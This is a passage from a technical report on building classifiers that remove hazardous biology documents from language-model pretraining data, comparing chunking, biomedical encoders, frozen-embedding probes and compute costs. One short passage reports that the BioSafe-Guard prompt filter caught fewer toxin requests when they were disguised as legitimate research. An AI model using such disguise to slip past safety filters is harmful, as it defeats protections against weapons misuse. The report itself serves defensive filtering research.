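A longer window helped Laya more after fine-tuning on passages buried in boilerplate. The original model answered 60% of questions correctly when the passage came first, but only 38% when 100 tokens of office boilerplate came before it. Raising the window limit to 2,048 tokens gained 6.2 points. Khan and T then fine-tuned Laya on examples that included passages buried in 100 to 900 words of boilerplate, and the longer window gained this version 21.6 points.

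The benefit of that training depended on the filler. Compared with a version fine-tuned only on short texts, accuracy on visible passages rose by 27.6 points when the test filler was also office boilerplate and by 13.2 when it was encyclopedic sentences. Accuracy did not improve when the filler came from the other tasks' texts. The test used synthetic documents and only 177 passages, so the sizes of these gains may not transfer. Still, a student should train on documents with the same lengths and mixture of surrounding text as the corpus.

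The alternative is chunking, which means splitting the document into pieces and scoring each one. When Khan and T moved a 312-token window along the text, accuracy rose by 11.9 points over the default, but the model had to run six to eleven times per document. For the two versions without long training examples, chunking beat the 2,048-token window by 7 to 8 points. Chunking also helped an Italian search model in *ItColBERT* (2026), whose 512-token window covered only 20.2% of the text in a collection of long documents. Splitting the documents and keeping each one's best chunk score raised the share of relevant documents among the top 100 results from 68.5% to 75.5%, without retraining.

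*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) provides some evidence for processing documents whole. A search model based on ModernBERT scored 43.1 on company reports longer than 8,192 tokens when it processed each report whole, and 25.4 when it used sliding windows. But those windows were 8,192 tokens long, and the task was to find passages that match a query, so the result is weak evidence about how well short chunks work in a classifier.

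The developer also has to combine the results for each chunk into one decision about the document. One of the comparison models in *EpiLens* (2026), a study of epidemiology papers, runs a frozen ModernBERT on each window of a long paper and averages the resulting embeddings. Averaging is reasonable when the whole paper concerns the subject, but it can hide a single hazardous passage, as fastText's averaging does. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) describes earlier work that fed the outputs for 200-token chunks into a second small network. The simplest rule for a hazard filter is to flag a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

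This rule raises the false-positive rate for long documents. If the rate per chunk is f and the chunks are independent, a harmless document with n chunks gets flagged with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.5%:

| Chunks in the document | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 22.2% |

Suppose one document in 1,000 is hazardous and the student catches 95% of the hazardous ones. Precision would be 16% if every document were one chunk long, but 1.9% if every document had ten chunks.

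Real chunks are not independent, because the chunks of one document share a subject and a style. If one chunk of a virology paper causes a false alarm, the next is more likely to cause one too. A document with several false alarms is still only one wrongly flagged document, so this clustering lowers the document's false-alarm rate. For ten chunks, the rate lies between 0.5%, if all the chunks of a document cause false alarms together, and 5%, if no document has more than one. Long scientific papers are still at the greatest risk, since they have many chunks and share vocabulary with hazardous documents.

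To keep the false-alarm rate for a document of ten independent chunks at 0.5%, the developer has to raise the threshold until each chunk's rate is about 0.05%, which lowers recall on each chunk. Lower recall matters less for documents with several hazardous chunks. If the student catches 70% of hazardous chunks, it catches about 97% of documents that have three of them, again assuming independence, but only 70% of documents that have one. Requiring two flagged chunks would cut the document false-alarm rate at f = 0.5% from 4.9% to 0.1%, but it would miss almost every document with only one hazardous chunk.

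The developer could instead remove only the flagged chunks. This would remove about 0.5% of harmless text regardless of document length, but it would leave the rest of each hazardous document in the corpus, including any hazardous chunks the student missed.

When a hazard fills only a few paragraphs of a paper, it is safer to have the teacher label each chunk separately. If every chunk inherits the document's label, the paper's reference list is labeled hazardous too, and the student may learn to flag reference lists. Rathi and Radford found that coarse labels did little harm for medicine, where most of a medical page is medical.

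### Technical vocabulary

ModernBERT's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. The vocabulary has 50,368 entries, compared with about 30,000 for BERT, so the tokenizer should on average break technical words into fewer pieces.

Split words are less of a problem for an encoder than for fastText, because an encoder can combine the pieces through attention. It can also infer from the neighbouring words that an unfamiliar string of letters and digits names a strain, but it has to learn what makes that strain dangerous from pretraining or the labelled examples. Split words also fill the window faster, so each chunk of a page dense with technical names holds fewer words.

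Several groups have pretrained encoders on scientific text to supply more of this knowledge. SciBERT was pretrained on scientific papers and has a vocabulary built from them. BioBERT and BioLinkBERT were pretrained on biomedical papers, and BioLinkBERT's training also used the links between papers. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) continued ModernBERT's pretraining on 160.5 billion tokens of biomedical papers and hospital notes, then on the notes alone.

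They compared the result with other encoders on two classification tasks. In ChemProt, the model classifies how a chemical and a protein in a research abstract interact. In Phenotype, it identifies which of 14 conditions a patient's notes mention. The scores are median F1 over five fine-tuning runs.

| Encoder | Window (tokens) | ChemProt | Phenotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioBERT | 512 | 89.5 | 26.6 |
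| BioMed-RoBERTa | 512 | 89.0 | 36.8 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 86.9 | 54.9 |
| ModernBERT-base | 8,192 | 89.5 | 48.4 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT-base | 8,192 | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| ModernBERT-large | 8,192 | 90.2 | 58.3 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT-large | 8,192 | 90.8 | 60.8 |

On abstracts, biomedical pretraining added 0.4 points to the base model and 0.6 to the large one, which could be chance. ModernBERT-base matched BioBERT, perhaps because its own pretraining data already included scientific papers. On patient notes, the extra pretraining added 9.7 points to the base model and 2.5 to the large one. These gains may be larger because notes are longer and full of abbreviations, but they may also reflect overlap in the data, since the test notes and some of the pretraining text come from the same hospital database, MIMIC-III.

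An encoder can also score worse after extra pretraining. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025) trained Clinical ModernBERT on abstracts, notes and medical codes, and it scored 2.6 points below plain ModernBERT-base on ChemProt. Sounack and colleagues point out that its training sequences were only 128 tokens long. They also found that the released model's settings appeared to follow BERT's architecture, so its scores may not be a fair test of domain pretraining.

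The comparison left out SciBERT and BioLinkBERT, so it doesn't show which biomedical encoder is best. But it suggests that a developer filtering scientific papers should start with plain ModernBERT, then try a biomedical version on the same labelled examples and expect a small difference.

### BioSafe-Guard: a biomedical encoder on short prompts

One published biosecurity filter suggests a larger benefit from biomedical pretraining. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes BioSafe-Guard, which was built to block requests for toxin designs before they reach a chatbot. The filter is BioLinkBERT-large with the one-layer head described above, fine-tuned on 300 prompts that ask for a toxin and 300 that ask for a harmless protein, all based on entries in a public protein database. Its mean F1 was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the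 prompts after training on the other four-fifths.

They then tested it on 631 new toxin prompts and 300 new harmless ones, alongside a BERT-large model fine-tuned on the same 600 examples. They also put each filter in front of Google's Gemini-3-Flash and gave it the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test on which Gemini scores 94.0% without a filter.

| | BioSafe-Guard | BERT-large |
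| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxin prompts blocked | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Harmless protein prompts blocked | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini's score on biology questions | 93.2% | 55.5% |

The third row implies that BERT-large blocked about four in ten of the biology questions that Gemini would otherwise have answered correctly, although the filters look equally good in the first two rows. With BERT-large as the filter, the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell by a similar proportion, from 82.4% to 48.5%. Every harmless training example was a request to design a protein, so neither filter was trained on ordinary biology questions labelled harmless. BERT-large apparently treated many of these questions as hazardous, while BioLinkBERT's pretraining seems to have helped it distinguish them from hazardous ones. This is a single pair of models, but developers of corpus filters should worry about the same failure,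 because a corpus contains far more ordinary biology than hazardous biology.

We can't tell from BioSafe-Guard's reported results how well it would work on web documents. Its prompts are requests, most of them written from one English template, and a request for a toxin states its purpose, whereas a paper or forum post may describe a method without saying what it is for. Detection fell to 92.0% when Quan and colleagues disguised requests as legitimate research. Web documents are also often much longer than a prompt, and BioLinkBERT's window is only 512 tokens, so a corpus filter would need to split documents into chunks, which would produce extra false alarms.

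The false-positive rate is also too uncertain for this purpose. Three blocked prompts out of 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, precision would be between about 3% and 33%, even if web documents were as easy to classify as the prompts.

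## Fitting a linear probe on frozen embeddings

With a linear probe, the developer runs the frozen model over the corpus once, saves an embedding of each document, and fits every later classifier on the saved embeddings. A fine-tuned encoder has to be run over the whole corpus again for each new definition of the hazard.

### One pass, many probes

The frozen model turns a document into token embeddings h₁ to hₙ, which the developer usually averages into one vector h. The probe is a logistic regression on that vector. It uses the same formula as a classification head, σ(w · h + b), and the same loss, but training changes only w and b, which is 769 numbers for an embedding of length 768. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single lowest point, so a standard solver finds the same answer every time and the developer doesn't have to choose a learning rate or random seed.

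Because the averaging and the probe are both linear,

w · h + b = (1/n) Σᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)

The document's score before σ is the average of the scores the probe would give its tokens. The probe therefore resembles a fastText model whose word weights depend on context. As in fastText, harmless text in a long document can dilute the effect of a short hazardous passage, though saving one embedding per chunk reduces the problem.

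ModernBERT-base needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to process a document of 1,000 tokens, and the probe adds about 1,500. An embedding of 768 half-precision numbers, at two bytes each, takes 1,536 bytes, so embeddings for 410 million documents take about 630 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive. If the developer splits 550 billion tokens into chunks of at most 512, the embeddings take roughly 2 TB.

If experts later widen the definition of the hazard, the teacher relabels the training sample, the developer fits a new w and b, and the new probe scores all 410 million saved embeddings. The scoring takes about as much arithmetic as running ModernBERT-base on two documents. The developer can add a filter for a second weapon type in the same way. When documents are added to the corpus later, only those documents need to be embedded.

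Saved embeddings can also help the developer find training examples. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten hazardous ones. The developer can instead look up the documents whose embeddings are closest to those of known hazardous documents and send them to the teacher.

Embeddings cannot always be reused. If the frozen model gives two documents nearly the same embedding, no probe can separate them reliably, however good the labels. Token-level filtering also rules out most reuse, because storing 768 numbers for each of 550 billion tokens would take about 845 terabytes. A developer who filters tokens has to run the probe while the model processes the corpus and save only the scores, so a new definition requires processing the corpus again.

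### Embedding-based filters in use

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built a filter of this kind to pick well-structured, informative pages from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web dataset. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a 100-language encoder with about 279 million parameters, and kept it frozen so that they could reuse its embeddings. For each language, they trained the filter on up to 80,000 examples of the text they wanted, mostly exam questions and instructions with answers, and an equal number of random web pages.

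They tried two ways of scoring the saved embeddings. One was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 256 units. The other used no classifier and scored each page by its similarity to the closest of 8,192 good examples. They also trained a fastText model on the same examples. To compare the filters, they trained language models with 1 billion parameters on the selected pages in five languages and ranked the results on each benchmark. A lower average rank is better.

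| Filter | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| MLP on XLM-RoBERTa embeddings | 4.35 |
| fastText | 7.17 |
| No filter | 8.72 |
| Similarity to the closest good example | 8.79 |

The similarity score did no better than leaving the data unfiltered, so the embeddings were useful only with a trained classifier on top. The score may still be good enough for finding candidate documents to label. The MLP can draw curved boundaries, which a linear probe cannot, so its lead over fastText may be larger than a linear probe's would be. The ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and Messmer and colleagues call fastText a promising alternative when compute is scarce.

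Their filter reads only the first 512 tokens of each page, assuming that the beginning represents the whole. That assumption is reasonable for judging writing quality, but a hazard filter that truncated papers this way would miss most methods sections.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on two open multilingual models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a harm filter built in a similar way. The developers scored toxicity in nine languages with small MLPs on XLM-RoBERTa embeddings and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. Removing a fixed share is simple, but it doesn't account for how common toxic documents are in each language. If 1% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least four in five of the removed documents would be non-toxic.

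### Luxical: embeddings from n-gram counts

Since nearly all of the cost lies in producing the embeddings, a cheaper embedding model makes the whole method cheaper. In *Luxical* (2025), Merrick, Fang and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, describe a model that computes embeddings on an ordinary processor without a transformer. The English version, Luxical-One, works as follows:

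1. It splits the text into tokens and counts which of about 2 million known five-token sequences occur. These are the most frequent sequences in a sample of FineWeb, an English web dataset. Luxical matches them exactly, so unrelated sequences never share a row as they do in fastText.
2. It gives less weight to sequences that are common everywhere, a standard scheme known as TF-IDF. The result is a list s of 2 million numbers, nearly all zero.
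3. It multiplies s by a learned matrix A. Only the non-zero entries matter, so the product is Σ sᵢaᵢ over the sequences that occur in the text, where aᵢ is the column of A for sequence i.
4. It passes the result through a few small layers to get an embedding of 192 numbers.

Luxical-One was trained on 50 million web documents to imitate a transformer embedding model, Arctic-2.0-M. The transformer's embeddings give a similarity score for every pair of documents in a batch of 3,072, and training adjusts Luxical-One until its own embeddings give a similar pattern of scores. This requires no labels. At half precision, Luxical-One's embeddings of 410 million documents would take about 157 GB.

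Merrick and colleagues timed Luxical-One on 100,000 web documents against MiniLM, a small transformer, and Qwen3-0.6B, a larger embedding model. Luxical-One on a laptop processor was nearly 100 times as fast as Qwen3-0.6B on a server GPU. MiniLM came closer to Luxical-One's speed but was still much slower, especially without a GPU. To test accuracy, they split each of 50,000 documents in half and used each model to find a document's other half among all the halves. Luxical-One and MiniLM ranked the correct half first much less often than Qwen3-0.6B did. When the correct half only had to appear somewhere in a longer list of results, Luxical-One clearly beat MiniLM and came close to Qwen3-0.6B.

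They also used Luxical-One to select training data. They trained an MLP on its frozen embeddings to rate web pages for quality, kept the best 60 billion of 600 billion tokens, and trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on them. They did the same with two existing quality filters, one based on fastText and one on a BERT-like encoder. The Luxical pipeline processed 23.1 MiB of text per second, the fastText pipeline 19.0, and the encoder pipeline 1.6 even with a GPU. The three resulting language models had similar accuracy, well above that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The MLP accounted for less than 0.25% of the Luxical pipeline's running time, so a developer who has saved the embeddings can rescore the corpus more than 400 times as fast as by rerunning the pipeline.

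The quality test is weak evidence of how well a classifier would find hazardous documents. The three filters had different designs and somewhat different training labels, yet they led to nearly the same result, so picking the best tenth of the web is probably too easy to separate good classifiers from mediocre ones. Merrick and colleagues recommend Luxical for coarse sorting and larger encoders for fine-grained ranking.

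Luxical-One probably ignores many of the technical terms that help a fastText hazard filter most, because a five-token sequence that contains a strain name is unlikely to be among the 2 million most frequent on the web. A developer could collect sequences from scientific papers and train a new version, though Merrick and colleagues didn't test this. The developer would also have to maintain the code, since DatologyAI says on the *Luxical* library's download page that it plans no active maintenance.

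### Rathi and Radford's medical probes

The most detailed published work on filtering pretraining data with probes is Rathi and Radford's classifier for medical text, which they used as a proxy for hazardous text. They wanted to score every token, so they needed token labels, which they got from a sparse autoencoder. This network breaks a model's internal embeddings into thousands of features, each responding to a fairly narrow kind of text.

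They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. One language model described each feature and another judged which descriptions were medical. After a quality check, 600 features remained. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" is labelled, not just "catheter".

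They labelled 128,000 documents in this way, about three-quarters of them academic texts and the rest web pages. They trained every probe on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. The validation set came from the same mixture, while the test set came only from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each frozen model, they trained a probe on the embeddings from each layer and kept the best one.

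Rathi and Radford chose probes over fine-tuning because they expected a probe to be less likely to learn accidental correlations, especially from noisy labels. They also wanted each token's embedding to reflect the text on both sides of it. They started with ModernBERT-large, then pretrained smaller models of their own, first an encoder in the style of the older RoBERTa and later pairs of ordinary language models. In each pair, one model reads left to right and the other right to left, and the probe uses the two embeddings of each token, concatenated. Rathi and Radford suspected that masked language modelling produces embeddings poorly suited to probes.

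| Frozen model | Pretraining text | F1 (validation) | F1 (test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT-large, 395M parameters | Web pages, code, papers | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa-style encoder, 65M | FineWeb-Edu | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pair of one-way models, 61M version | FineWeb-Edu | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with more medical text | Half FineWeb-Edu, half PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| 113M version | Half FineWeb-Edu, half PubMed | 0.844 | 0.885 |
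| 224M version (final) | Half FineWeb-Edu, half PubMed | 0.856 | 0.894 |

They also tried BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, SciBERT and BioLinkBERT and report that all five did worse than ModernBERT-large, but give no scores. SciBERT and BioLinkBERT are scientific encoders, so specialist pretraining was not enough to make a good frozen encoder.

For whole documents, Rathi and Radford fitted a probe on the final pair using labels from Claude Sonnet 4, a large Anthropic model. It reached an F1 of 0.922 on validation and 0.941 on the test set. Those scores can't be compared with the token scores, because the labels come from a different source and judging a whole document is usually easier than judging each word in it. They give no ModernBERT score for documents.

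They conclude that small models pretrained for the task beat large general ones. The evidence for this is thinner than the table suggests.

One reason is that they compared frozen embeddings and never fine-tuned ModernBERT. A masked encoder's embeddings may look worse frozen than they would after training on the labels. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT for their filter.

The final model is also not small. The paper describes its 61M version as two networks of 61 million parameters each, 122 million in total, and the listed settings imply that the 224M version is also two networks, with about 448 million parameters in total. Around 180 million of those are in look-up tables that need almost no computation, so the pair probably takes a little less compute to run than ModernBERT-large. The 65M encoder and the 61M pair are better evidence that a smaller model can beat ModernBERT-large,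 which they did by 0.014 and 0.036 on validation.

The test set also favours Rathi and Radford's own models. Its documents come from FineWeb-Edu, the dataset they pretrained those models on, whereas ModernBERT was pretrained on other text. This may be why the final model leads ModernBERT-large by 0.082 on the test set but only by 0.062 on the validation set, which is mostly academic text. A developer who pretrains a small model on the corpus it will filter can expect this advantage, but someone who downloads a ready-made model shouldn't.

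Medical pretraining contributed little to the gain. Replacing half of the pretraining text with PubMed articles raised the validation score by 0.004 and lowered the test score by 0.003. The largest improvement came from replacing the masked encoder with the pair of one-way models, which also nearly doubled the number of parameters. The remaining improvement came from making the pair bigger.

F1 in the table measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are noisy, so some of the apparent errors may be correct classifications. But when Rathi and Radford trained language models on the filtered text, the classifiers with better scores also made better filters.

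### When freezing helps

The usual argument for a probe is that a large network trained on few labels will overfit them. *Freeze, Diffuse, Decode (2025)* gives an example from biology, where the task was to predict which peptides (short chains of amino acids) kill particular bacteria. Fine-tuning a protein model was the best method with all the training data, but with 20 labelled peptides it was the weakest for every bacterial species. It trailed the frozen embeddings by up to about 0.14 in ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though its results varied so much that several of the gaps were not statistically significant. With 100 labels the methods were level.

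With text, how a classifier on frozen embeddings compares with fine-tuning depends on how the developer extracts the embeddings. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compared several such classifiers with fine-tuning on the same encoder, RoBERTa-large. The simplest was a plain probe on the last layer. A second probe put each text into a prompt with a blank, such as "… It was ___", and used the embedding at the blank. The paper's own method combined 16 such prompts with the plain text, took embeddings from 12 layers, fitted many simple classifiers with weights computed directly from a formula, and selected or averaged the best.

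The table gives average accuracy in per cent. All methods also used a separate set of up to 1,024 labelled examples to choose their settings.

| Datasets and training labels | Plain probe | Prompted probe | Combined frozen method | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 datasets, 64 labels | 77.3 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 87.8 |
| 11 datasets, 512 labels | 87.2 | 90.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| 11 datasets, 8,192 labels | 91.3 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
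| 6 new datasets, 512 labels | 63.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 70.2 |
| 6 new datasets, 8,192 labels | 69.5 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 |

The plain probe did worse than fine-tuning in every row, and the gap was widest with the fewest labels. Only the combined method beat fine-tuning when labels were scarce. Uddin and colleagues developed that method on the first 11 datasets, so the six new ones are the fairer test. On those six, the differences between the combined method and fine-tuning were too small and uneven to be conclusive. A stronger form of fine-tuning, which trains the encoder through a prompt, beat the combined method on the new datasets by 0.5 points with 512 labels and 1.3 points with 8,192.

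These results make Rathi and Radford's comparison harder to interpret. In the rows with at least 512 labels, fine-tuning scored 3.3 to 7.2 points higher than a plain probe on the same encoder. The tasks and measures differ, but a similar gain from fine-tuning ModernBERT-large could close much of the 6-point gap between the frozen version and their final model.

The combined method also loses most of a probe's advantages for scanning a corpus. It runs the encoder 17 times on every text, so a full pass would take 17 times as much compute. The prompts also depend on the task, so a developer who changed the definition of the hazard might have to write new ones and run them over the corpus again. Uddin and colleagues recommend the method for a service where one frozen encoder handles many tasks, which is a different problem from scanning billions of documents. A developer who can use a large language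 model to label documents can usually get thousands of labels, so the case for freezing the encoder is strongest when human experts have to do the labelling.

Fine-tuning occasionally fails outright. Across all learning rates, 4 of Uddin and colleagues' 264 fine-tuning runs gave nearly every text the same label, as did 20 of 264 runs with LoRA, a variant that needs less compute. None of the 329 runs of the combined method did. Checking accuracy on held-out examples catches nearly all of these failures.

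### Noisy labels and accidental correlations

A probe with a thousand or so weights can't memorise individual mislabelled documents as easily as a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. But if the teacher makes a consistent mistake, such as marking every paper on vaccine design as hazardous, the probe will learn it as readily as a fine-tuned encoder would.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of consistent label errors by fitting probes on a tiny pair of models (the 13M version) and using those probes' labels to train a probe on the final 224M pair. The new probe was more accurate than the weak one on tokens but consistently worse on documents, so a developer who filters whole documents has little reason to rely on a probe to correct a poor teacher. Rathi and Radford didn't fine-tune a model on the same labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether freezing helps.

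The evidence is mixed for the other half of their argument, that probes resist accidental correlations. Uddin and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested them on others. The combined frozen method did better than prompt-based fine-tuning when the training reviews came from one film dataset. That advantage did not hold across six training datasets, where an earlier version of the frozen method scored 90.2%, plain fine-tuning 91.1% and prompt-based fine-tuning 90.1%. They decline to claim that freezing makes a classifier more robust. A hazard probe therefore needs the same matched negatives and held-out sources as any other student.

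### When documents share their vocabulary

The frozen method lost most clearly on CoLA, a test of whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable. Acceptable and unacceptable sentences in CoLA use much the same words, arranged differently. With 512 or more labels, every fine-tuned model beat the combined frozen method. With 16 labels per class, no method scored much above the 69.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer.

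A probe can only use distinctions that the embeddings already make, so separating a laboratory protocol from a news story about it poses a difficulty similar to the one with grammar. Beskorovainyi gave much the same explanation for why the frozen MiniLM probe was outperformed on product names.

The frozen model also needs to have learned the subject. Rathi and Radford fitted probes on language models whose training data they had filtered to remove medicine. These models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but the models trained with token filtering did much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Embeddings from a model that has seen little of a field can apparently be used to separate unfamiliar text from familiar text, but not one kind of unfamiliar text from another. A developer who wants to separate hazardous virology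 from ordinary virology should therefore take embeddings from a model trained on plenty of virology, which rules out an earlier, filtered model.

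## Costing a full pass over the corpus

Every kind of student needs at least one full pass over the corpus. The cost of a pass is

GPU-hours = tokens read / (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

A corpus of 10 billion documents averaging 1,000 tokens each contains 10 trillion tokens. A GPU that processes 50,000 tokens per second processes 180 million per hour, so a full pass takes about 55,600 GPU-hours. On 512 GPUs, that is about four and a half days.

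"Tokens read" can differ from the size of the corpus. If the developer splits documents into 512-token windows that advance 256 tokens at a time, the student processes most tokens in long documents twice, and the cost nearly doubles. If the developer truncates every document at 512 tokens, the student processes at most 5.1 trillion tokens, and the cost falls by about half or more.

Labelling the training data and fine-tuning the classifier take little compute compared with the full pass. In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, the 32-billion-parameter teacher labelled 1.4 documents per second on each GPU, so 200,000 training documents would take about 40 GPU-hours. Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned ModernBERT-base at about 24.5 patents per second on one NVIDIA L4, a small server GPU. At that speed, five epochs on 200,000 similar texts would take about 11 hours.

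### Measured speeds

The assumed 50,000 tokens per second is close to the measured speed of ModernBERT-large on a consumer graphics card. The table converts each measured speed into hours for 10 trillion tokens. The last row uses the average speed of a real run, in which Essential AI labelled 24 trillion tokens with a 500-million-parameter language model.

| Student | Hardware | Text length | Tokens per second | Hours for 10 trillion tokens | Source |
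| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fastText with bigrams | One CPU thread | About 16 words | About 230,000 | 12,000 (CPU) | Joulin and colleagues |
| ModernBERT-base | RTX 4090 | 512 tokens | 148,100 | 18,800 | Warner and colleagues |
| ModernBERT-base | RTX 4090 | 4,102 tokens on average | 133,800 | 20,800 | Warner and colleagues |
| ModernBERT-large | RTX 4090 | 512 tokens | 52,300 | 53,100 | Warner and colleagues |
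| ModernBERT-large | RTX 4090 | 4,102 tokens on average | 49,800 | 55,800 | Warner and colleagues |
| DeBERTaV3-large | RTX 4090 | 512 tokens | 24,600 | 113,000 | Warner and colleagues |
| 0.5-billion-parameter language model | AMD MI300X | About 1,000 tokens on average | About 74,000 | 37,500 | *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* |

The fastText speed is an estimate based on Joulin and colleagues' report that one thread tagged 543,424 photo captions in 50 seconds. Their training captions averaged about 16 words. If the test captions were as long, the thread processed about 180,000 words per second, or 230,000 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word.

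A hazard filter would probably run faster than that, because it has only two classes, while the program had to pick each caption's best tag from about 312,000. Training the same model, which takes more arithmetic per word than scoring, ran at about 800,000 words per second per thread. At that speed the pass would take about 2,700 thread-hours. Using sequences of up to four words instead of two would double the number of look-ups and cancel some of the speedup.

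The encoder speeds depend heavily on the machine and the software. Sounack and colleagues measured 76,200 tokens per second for ModernBERT on 512-token texts, about half the speed Warner and colleagues measured for the base model. Their speed for the original BERT was also about half of Warner and colleagues' figure, so the difference probably comes from the test setup rather than the models. At the slower speed, the pass would take 36,500 GPU-hours instead of 18,800.

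### Encoders against language models

Yousefiramandi and Cooney timed ModernBERT-base and several fine-tuned language models on the same patents and the same L4 GPU. The language models had a classification head, so they did not have to write out an answer.

| Model | Size relative to ModernBERT-base | Patents per second | Slowdown relative to ModernBERT-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT-base | 1 | 93.5 | 1 |
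| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 4.5 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21 | 1.9 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 0.7 | 128 |

If the 10 billion documents were as long as these patents, ModernBERT-base would need about 30,000 L4-hours and Llama-3.2-3B about 1.5 million.

The slowdown is about two and a half times what you would expect from the difference in size, and the setup probably explains much of the excess. To fit the language models on the GPU, Yousefiramandi and Cooney stored the weights as 4-bit numbers, which often slows the arithmetic, and ran only four texts at a time. A developer with a bigger GPU and faster software would see a smaller slowdown.

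Classification is even slower when the model generates its answer as text. Gemma-3-270m, which has less than twice as many parameters as ModernBERT-base, processed only 5.1 patents per second this way.

A slow language model can still be useful as a teacher for a smaller one. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained a ModernBERT-base student partly on the true labels and partly on the probabilities that their fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B gave to each class. On the first collection of patents, the student's F1 was 0.845, against 0.873 for the teacher and 0.852 for ModernBERT-base trained on the true labels alone. On the second, the student scored 0.851, the teacher 0.858, and the model trained on labels alone 0.806, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have helped only there. That gain is uncertain because each result comes from one random seed and the teacher failed to train properly in three of four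 runs on the second collection.

### What two real passes cost

Essential AI ran its student over 23.6 billion web documents containing 24 trillion tokens. The run took roughly a week on 512 AMD MI300X cards, or about 90,000 GPU-hours. The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model that Essential AI fine-tuned on labels from the 32-billion-parameter teacher. It labeled every document in 12 categories, including subject, page type and quality.

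Before the run, Essential AI measured how much each simplification sped up the work. The last column below applies the measured speeds to 10 billion documents.

| Model and output | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 10 billion documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, full instructions, long answer | 1.40 | 1,980,000 |
| Student, full instructions, long answer | 5.07 | 548,000 |
| Student, full instructions, short answer | 50.91 | 54,600 |
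| Student, no instructions, short answer | 70.28 | 39,500 |
| Student, no instructions, classification head | 189.23 | 14,700 |

The largest saving came from shortening the student's answer from 791 tokens to 51, because a language model generates its answer one token at a time. Essential AI could drop the instructions because fine-tuning had already taught the student the task. The real run used the fourth setup and averaged about 73 documents per second per GPU, so the benchmark had predicted the cost to within about 4%.

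Essential AI did not use a classification head, but notes that one would be faster and could also produce a reusable embedding of each document. A hazard filter usually needs only one score per document, so it has little need to generate text.

The small student lost little accuracy. On a fresh sample of 102.6 million documents, it found 97.6% of the pages from known mathematics sites and flagged 0.52% of the sample, nearly matching the teacher's result on the earlier mathematics test. In that earlier test, fastText missed a quarter of the pages and flagged about seven times as large a share of the sample. Mathematics pages may be easier to find than hazardous ones, but these results suggest that a stronger student can be worth tens of thousands of GPU-hours when the classifier must flag few documents.

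An earlier project, FineWeb-Edu, used far less compute to classify its corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 web pages for educational value. They then fitted a linear regression on the frozen embeddings of Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an encoder about the size of BERT-base, and ran it over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The pass took 6,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, which are fast data-centre GPUs.

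Dividing 15 trillion tokens by 6,000 GPU-hours gives about 694,000 tokens per second, nearly five times ModernBERT-base's speed on an RTX 4090. Truncation probably explains much of the difference. Snowflake says the regular window for this family of encoders is 512 tokens, and the example code for a related model, NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier*, cuts every text at 512. If FineWeb's documents averaged 1,000 tokens, as Essential AI's did, a student that stopped at 512 would have processed at most 7.7 trillion tokens, or about 356,000 per second. In that case, a developer who used the 6,000-hour figure to budget for scanning whole documents would underestimate the cost by at least a factor of two.

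### What moves the numbers

**Document length** affects the speed of some encoders much more than others. In Warner and colleagues' tests, ModernBERT-base was 16% slower on texts of 8,192 tokens than on texts of 512. GTE-en-MLM-base, which has the same maximum length, slowed by 62%, from 123,700 tokens per second to 46,800. In Sounack and colleagues' tests, Clinical ModernBERT, with its BERT-style settings, was faster than ModernBERT on short texts and much slower on long ones. Developers should therefore time the exact model file the filter will use, on documents as long as those in the corpus.

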